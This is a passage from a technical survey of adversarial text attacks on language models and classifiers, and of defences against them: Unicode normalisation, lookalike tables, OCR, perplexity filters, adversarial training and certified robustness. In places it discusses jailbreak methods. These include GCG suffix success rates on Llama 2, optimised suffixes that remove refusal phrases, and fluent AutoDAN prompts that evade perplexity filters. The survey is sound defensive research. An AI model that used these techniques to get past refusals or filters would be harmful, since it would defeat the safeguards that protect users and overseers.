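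Reported success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B range from 17% in Ciosek and colleagues' tests to 84% for Zou and colleagues' universal suffix. These tests used different requests, computing budgets and methods of judging replies. The judging method alone can make a large difference. When Akar applied his own classifier to the published outputs of a related attack, he found a substantially lower success rate than the attack's paper had reported.

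### Using the same search to study models

Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt because a model may fail a hand-written prompt due to its wording, so each prompt gives only a lower limit on what the model knows. Optimised prompts raised that limit. With its weights unchanged, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly with an optimised prompt and 85.2% with a hand-written one. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, the first answer was correct 43.3% of the time with optimised prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

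The optimised prompts are hard to interpret. The best one for RoBERTa, for example, added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. The search also used labelled examples, so some of the information may have come from the prompt rather than the model, although a few tokens can't hold much.

Akar used GCG to investigate whether text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector, a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. To make a vector for German, he averaged the activations on German texts and subtracted the average on English ones. He then replaced GCG's target sentence with target activations:

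L(s) = Σ ‖h(s) − h*‖²

Here h(s) is the activation produced by suffix s, h* is the activation with the steering vector added, and the sum runs over several layers and token positions. The rest of the search is unchanged.

For German, Akar reports that the suffixes reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. Results varied with the set-up, and the token search performed much worse on Gemma in the earlier comparison with free embeddings. A vector meant to stop models refusing was harder to match. The suffixes removed the usual refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier often still labelled the responses as non-compliant. Akar also explored the reverse, deriving a steering vector from an optimised suffix.

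*TROPT* describes other uses, including recovering the prompt behind a generated image and checking whether a model has memorised its training text. If a short optimised prompt makes a model reproduce a much longer passage, the model has probably memorised the passage, because the prompt is too short to contain it.

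## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defender can clean the text before the model reads it, train the model to withstand attacks, or try to prove that no permitted edit changes the answer. Cleaning takes the fewest resources and works best against hidden edits.

### Why normalisation misses the Cyrillic а

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look the same, like the two ways of storing é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as an ordinary 5 and a superscript 5. The standard form NFC merges only canonically equivalent characters, while NFKC merges both kinds.

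| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + separate accent | é | é |
| ﬁ (a single joined character) | ﬁ | fi |
| 𝔗 (a mathematical letter) | 𝔗 | T |
| ⁵ | ⁵ | 5 |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |

Neither form of Unicode normalisation changes the Cyrillic а, because Unicode does not treat it as equivalent to the Latin a. When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC before running their detector of machine-written text, the success rate of the lookalike attack stayed at 41%.

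NFKC can also change what a text means. It turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". In its FAQ, *Normalization*, it recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames.

### Mapping lookalikes to one form

Undoing lookalike swaps requires a separate table of characters that resemble each other. Creanga and Dinu used such a table to cut the attack's success rate to 2%.

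*Baszta* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful Polish text, reports a similar result. Six kinds of disguise, including lookalikes and inserted spaces, changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions on average. Cleaning the text first reduced this to 3.0%, and lookalikes no longer changed any predictions.

A table of lookalike characters protects only against the characters it lists. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) compares detectors of fraudulent business emails. A detector built on hand-designed text features caught 93.12% of altered fraudulent emails with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. A detector based on word counts caught about 99% either way, so the need for a table also depends on the detector.

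The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a standard procedure for comparing suspicious strings. It converts each string to a "skeleton" by separating accents from their letters, removing invisible characters and replacing each remaining character with one that stands for all its lookalikes. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, so "paypal" matches a version containing Cyrillic lookalikes.

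Skeletons are useful for comparing names but make poor input for a language model. For example, the procedure replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase l, so "11 dollars" becomes "ll dollars". The Consortium describes skeletons as an intermediate form that programs should not display.

Combining the list of lookalikes with NFKC normalisation can also cause errors. The blog post *confusable detection without nfkc*, by paultendo, identifies 31 characters that the two treat differently. For example, the list changes the old-fashioned long s (ſ) to "f", but NFKC changes it to "s", so the result depends on which step runs first.

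### What cleaning does to other languages

A table that converts every Cyrillic а to a Latin a would damage ordinary Russian text. It would turn "папа" into a word with two Cyrillic and two Latin letters, which is the kind of mixture an attacker creates.

A safer rule is to convert letters only in words that mix scripts. But the Consortium points out that someone can write a word that looks like "scope" entirely in Cyrillic, and a check for mixed scripts would miss it. The defender then has to work out the intended language from the surrounding text.

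Removing invisible characters can also damage legitimate text. In Persian, the same letters mean "names" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Sinhala, removing a zero-width joiner from the name "Sri Lanka" makes "Sri" look wrong. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that standard spellings of common verbs contain the non-joiner but informal spellings often vary, and recommends documenting any normalisation rules.

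Emojis can break too. Di Cristofaro explains that the face with spiral eyes is two emojis linked by an invisible joiner. Without the joiner, the reader sees two separate pictures.

The Consortium therefore recommends that systems that accept joiners in identifiers allow them only in contexts where they normally affect a word's appearance. Some attacks remain possible, because a permitted joiner sometimes makes no visible difference.

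Defenders can handle the other hidden edits more simply. They can undo a reordering attack by putting the stored characters in the order the screen shows them. They can also apply any backspaces or warn the user about them, because ordinary text rarely contains any.

### Reading the text from a picture

A more general defence is to render the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the result to the model. An edit that doesn't change the image can't change the OCR output.

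The team that tested the four kinds of hidden edit tried OCR as a defence for an English-to-French translation model, using 500 attacked sentences for each kind. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. Some lookalikes got through because the software misread them more often than ordinary letters.

OCR also made mistakes on unaltered text, which lowered the model's BLEU score by 6.2%. The defender doesn't have to retrain the translation model, but translation quality drops even for users who never face an attack.

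Defences may have greater drawbacks for languages that use more than one script. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counts 359 lookalike errors in its test set, about half of them single substitutions. A dictionary-based spelling checker can miss such errors because it flags only words that are not in its dictionary.

OCR software can also be attacked. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes altered images that make it misread words. That attack is harder here because the defender draws the image, so the attacker can choose characters but cannot adjust individual pixels. The attacker can still search for characters that people read correctly but the software misreads.

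### Correcting misspellings first

None of these methods corrects visible misspellings, since "dul" looks different from "dull" on the screen. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a second model in front of the classifier to restore the intended words.

The word recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping inner letters doesn't change this representation, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are represented identically. A recurrent network processes the representations in order and uses the context to predict each correct word. It is trained on ordinary text with artificial misspellings, so it needs no labels and can work with several classifiers.

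The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for any other word. Pruthi and colleagues tested three fallbacks on BERT with film-review sentences: passing the word on unchanged, using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000, and replacing the word with "a", which carries no sentiment. The attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit, then added a second edit if none of those worked.

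| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits | Words restored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

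The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = (number of different outputs) / (number of misspellings tried)

If the recogniser converts 100 misspellings of a word into 30 different outputs, an attacker who tries them all has 30 chances to mislead the classifier, compared with 11 chances if there are only 11 outputs. For BERT, the average sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% when they were replaced with "a". Using "a" restores fewer unknown words correctly, but it gives the attacker fewer distinct outputs to try.

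The loss of accuracy on unaltered text depends on the task. Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by only 2 percentage points. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. When unknown words were left unchanged, accuracy stayed at 89% on unaltered pairs and fell only to 81.5% after two edits. These last figures come from 200 sentence pairs.

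### Rejecting improbable text

Optimised triggers and suffixes often look like random fragments, so a defender can measure a text's perplexity with a language model and reject the text if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. The filter needs no examples of attacks and leaves the protected model unchanged.

The threshold is hard to set because the perplexity of ordinary text varies widely. Creanga and Dinu measured human writing with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 19.3. A threshold two standard deviations above the average, about 79, would still reject some legitimate texts. Typos, computer code or an unfamiliar language could easily push a text above it.

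A long text can also hide a short trigger. Suppose a 40-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has one of 10,000. Their combined perplexity is

exp[(40 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 10,000) / 60] ≈ 159

which is well above 79. If the request has 400 tokens, the combined figure is only about 27, and the text passes. The defender can solve this problem by scoring each stretch of 20 tokens separately, but more stretches mean more chances to reject an honest text by mistake.

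Readable attacks are harder to filter by perplexity. AutoDAN's texts had lower perplexity than typical user prompts, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject most ordinary requests. Many synonym attacks and natural triggers such as "combined energy efficiency" also consist of normal words. A perplexity filter removes the crudest attacks and makes attackers work harder to produce fluent text.

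### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss, while adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after the worst permitted edit:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [max over δ of J(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner search represents the attacker and the outer one the defender. Finding the worst edit exactly would take too long, so the defender uses a fast, approximate attack at each training step.

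Ebrahimi and colleagues compared three ways to make the altered inputs for their character-level news classifier: using HotFlip's gradient-chosen flips, adding noise to the character embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, and changing letters at random.

| Training | Errors on unaltered text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Gradient-chosen flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |
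| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |

Training on gradient-chosen flips helped the most. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text, with about 47 fewer mistakes on 7,600 news items, though chance may explain part of that gain. Training on random flips gave almost no protection, even though it also exposed the classifier to many misspellings.

The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of items because the version used at test time was stronger than the one used in training. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once for each text and applied all the top-ranked flips together, changing 20% of the characters. Those flips may work badly as a group, because each one changes the gradient used to choose the others. The test-time attack used beam search, which recomputes the gradient after each flip, so it could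 find combinations that the classifier had not been trained on.

The table also covers only flips. Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of training and testing because these take longer to generate, so the results don't show how well the protection extends to them.

### Training on shifted embeddings and activations

Embedding noise is much cheaper than a search for real text. If g is the gradient at an embedding, a common choice is to shift the embedding by

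r = ε · g / ‖g‖

If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 0.1 the shift is (0.06, 0.08). The model then trains on the shifted embedding with the original label. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes RoSeq, a system that uses this kind of shift, without adding training texts, to recognise names in misspelled text.

A defender can do the same deeper in the network by shifting the activations of a middle layer. For a large language model, this replaces a slow search over tokens with a few gradient steps. The model learns to answer correctly despite disturbances to its internal representation of the input, whatever text might cause them.

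But small shifts may not prepare a model for real edits. In the earlier example with two-dimensional embeddings, "slow" was 1.02 away from "dull", so training with shifts of up to 0.5 would never reach it. Larger shifts would reach it but would also include many points that match no word, and the model might lose accuracy learning to handle them. This may be why embedding noise protected the news classifier less than real flips did.

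### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against two attacks, using film-review sentences. Their own attack, Charmer, was limited to one character edit, while TextGrad uses gradients to replace whole tokens. They tested BERT against both character edits and token replacements, and averaged the defended models' results over five training runs.

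| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Success of character attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Each kind of training helped only against the kind of edit it targeted. Training against word replacements also lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points and may have made the model slightly weaker against misspellings. Accuracy was 5 points lower with training against Charmer, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. Some of that 5-point gap may come from other differences in training, because the ordinary classifier seems to be a publicly available one that they did not train.

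Pruthi and colleagues got much weaker results from adversarial training. After a one-letter attack, their adversarially trained BERT was 47.0% accurate, compared with 45.8% without the training. Adding randomly misspelled texts to the training data lowered accuracy to 41.0%. They found that the models learned the attacked training texts well but did not generalise to attacks on new words. Their word recogniser did better, perhaps because it learned which word each misspelling stood for, whereas the classifier learned only from labels marking whole reviews as positive or negative.

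A newer experiment combines training and cleaning. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on about 1.5 million texts, some from a collection that includes attacked versions. They compared raw and cleaned text at each stage. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

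| Training text | Text at test time | Detected, attacks included | Detected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Cleaning the training text turned many attacked examples back into exact copies of their originals, and the team then removed these copies as duplicates. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts from the attacked collection. The detector could not learn from those attacks, so it did badly on raw text. The best arrangement kept the attacked examples for training and cleaned the text only at test time.

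Two of the twelve attacks accounted for almost all of the difference between the worst and best arrangements. Detection rose from 11.1% to 97.0% for lookalikes and from 1.1% to 97.0% for invisible characters. Detection on unattacked text was also 97.0%, as expected if cleaning restores the original exactly. Mady and colleagues limit their claims to English. Their cleaning step strips accents and all invisible formatting characters, which would damage text in many other languages.

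### Models that read bytes or pixels

Another approach is to change the units the model reads. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* describes ByT5, a language model that reads raw UTF-8 bytes, as markedly more robust to noise than models that read word pieces. One wrong letter changes only one or two bytes and doesn't affect how the rest of the word is split. But the model has to process longer sequences, because an 11-letter English word that might be a single token takes 11 bytes.

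A model that handles random noise well may still be vulnerable to an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues compared classifiers that split text into different units and let the attacker make the most harmful one-letter edit.

| Units the classifier reads | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy after one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% |
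| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% |

The word-level classifier lost the least because it converts most misspellings of a word to the same unknown token. A character-level model can respond differently to each misspelling, so the attacker has more options. A byte-level model has the same weakness, and lookalike characters can also mislead it because bytes don't encode what a letter looks like.

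A model that reads text as images is completely protected against hidden edits that leave the image unchanged, because it receives the same input and must give the same answer. It needs no table of lookalikes or separate OCR step. It has no such guarantee against visible misspellings, or against lookalikes that differ by even a few pixels in the chosen font.

Eger and colleagues gave their models character embeddings based on how each character looks, so a Latin a and a Cyrillic а start with similar embeddings. They tested this defence alongside adversarial training and rule-based replacement of lookalikes.

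### Proving that no allowed edit works

All the success rates so far depend on how well the attacker searches. Certified robustness removes this dependence by proving that no edit in a defined set changes the model's answer.

To guard against word replacements, the defender first lists the substitutes allowed for each word. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number and labels a review negative when the numbers add up to more than zero. In "It was a dull film", the first three words have no substitutes and together add 0.3 to the total.

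| Word | Allowed versions and their contributions | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull 3.0, tedious 3.2, slow 1.1 | 1.1 |
| film | film 0.2, movie 0.1, flick −0.6 | −0.6 |

The lowest possible total is 0.3 + 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.8, which is above zero, so none of the nine versions can change the label. The method saves far more work on longer texts. Ten words with ten substitutes each give 11^10 versions, or about 26 billion, but the defender needs to check only 110 contributions.

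Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, so an exact minimum is usually too hard to compute. Jia and colleagues (2019) instead bounded a network's output over all allowed word substitutions. In the usual form of this method, the defender finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate, then calculates the range of each later value in the network from the ranges before it. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

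These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose one unit of a network computes h₁ = x, another h₂ = −x, and the output is h₁ + h₂ + 0.5. The output is always 0.5. But if x can be anything from −1 to 1, each unit has that same range, and the calculated range for the output is −1.5 to 2.5. The calculation treats the two units as independent, although they always cancel out, so the method can't certify a safe prediction. Defenders can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this limits what the network can learn and may lower its accuracy.

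For misspellings, Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a model k-robust on a text if no combination of up to k character edits changes its answer. Checking this by trying every combination is practical only for very small k. In the earlier example of a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, allowing a second edit raises the number of versions from about 28,000 to as many as 800 million.

A defender can avoid this count by bounding the effect of each edit. Suppose the correct label's logit is at least 2.4 higher than any other label's, and the defender can prove that one edit never reduces this lead by more than 0.5. Four edits can then reduce it by at most 2.0, so the prediction is certified against up to four edits. Five edits could reduce it by 2.5, so the proof doesn't cover five, although there may be no set of five edits that changes the prediction.

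A certificate also covers only the edits in the chosen set. If the list of substitutes for "dull" leaves out "slow-moving", the proof does not cover that word. But a defender who includes words that change the meaning forces the model to ignore differences that should matter.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence often looks strong against attacks that someone designed before it existed. A fair test lets the attacker adapt. If D is a cleaning step and f is the model, the attacker should search for an altered text x′ that maximises the loss of the whole system:

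max over x′ of J(f(D(x′)), y)

A lookup table or spelling corrector may have no useful gradient, but an attacker who can see output scores can still test candidate inputs on the complete system. An attacker can also respond to a perplexity filter by adding a fluency term to the loss, and to a table of lookalikes by choosing characters missing from the table.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran such a test on two defences against misspellings, Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and *Robust Encodings* (2020). *Robust Encodings* groups words that typos could confuse and gives the classifier only the group's code. If every permitted typo of a word leads to the same code, none of them can affect the prediction.

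Earlier tests of both defences had restricted the attacker to the following rules:

- Edit each word at most once.
- Leave the first and last letters alone.
- Leave words of fewer than four letters alone.
- Use only lowercase English letters.

The table shows how often Charmer succeeded with all the rules in place, with one rule removed at a time, and with no rules.

| Rules for the attacker | Word recogniser | Robust Encodings |
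|---|---|---|
| All rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| May edit a word again | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| May edit short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| May change last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| May change first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| May use other characters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

*Robust Encodings* stopped almost every attack that followed the rules, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 8.5 percentage points. It failed almost completely when attacks could use characters other than lowercase English letters. Without any rules, Charmer needed an average of only 1.28 edits against the word recogniser, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against undefended BERT.

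The rules were there because people read a word more easily when its first and last letters are intact. But an attacker doesn't need every word to stay readable if the reader can still understand the sentence, and inserting a space or a capital letter usually makes the text only slightly harder to read, so the rules helped the defences more than they preserved readability.

*Baszta* acknowledges the same limitation in its own results. Its cleaning step reverses disguises that the researchers created themselves, and three of the six also appeared in the training data. They conclude that it works against the disguises they can generate, which doesn't show that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

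Knowing the defence helps an attacker less when cleaning restores the original text exactly. If a system always removes a certain invisible character, inserting it does nothing, and the attacker has to find another edit, possibly one that readers can see.
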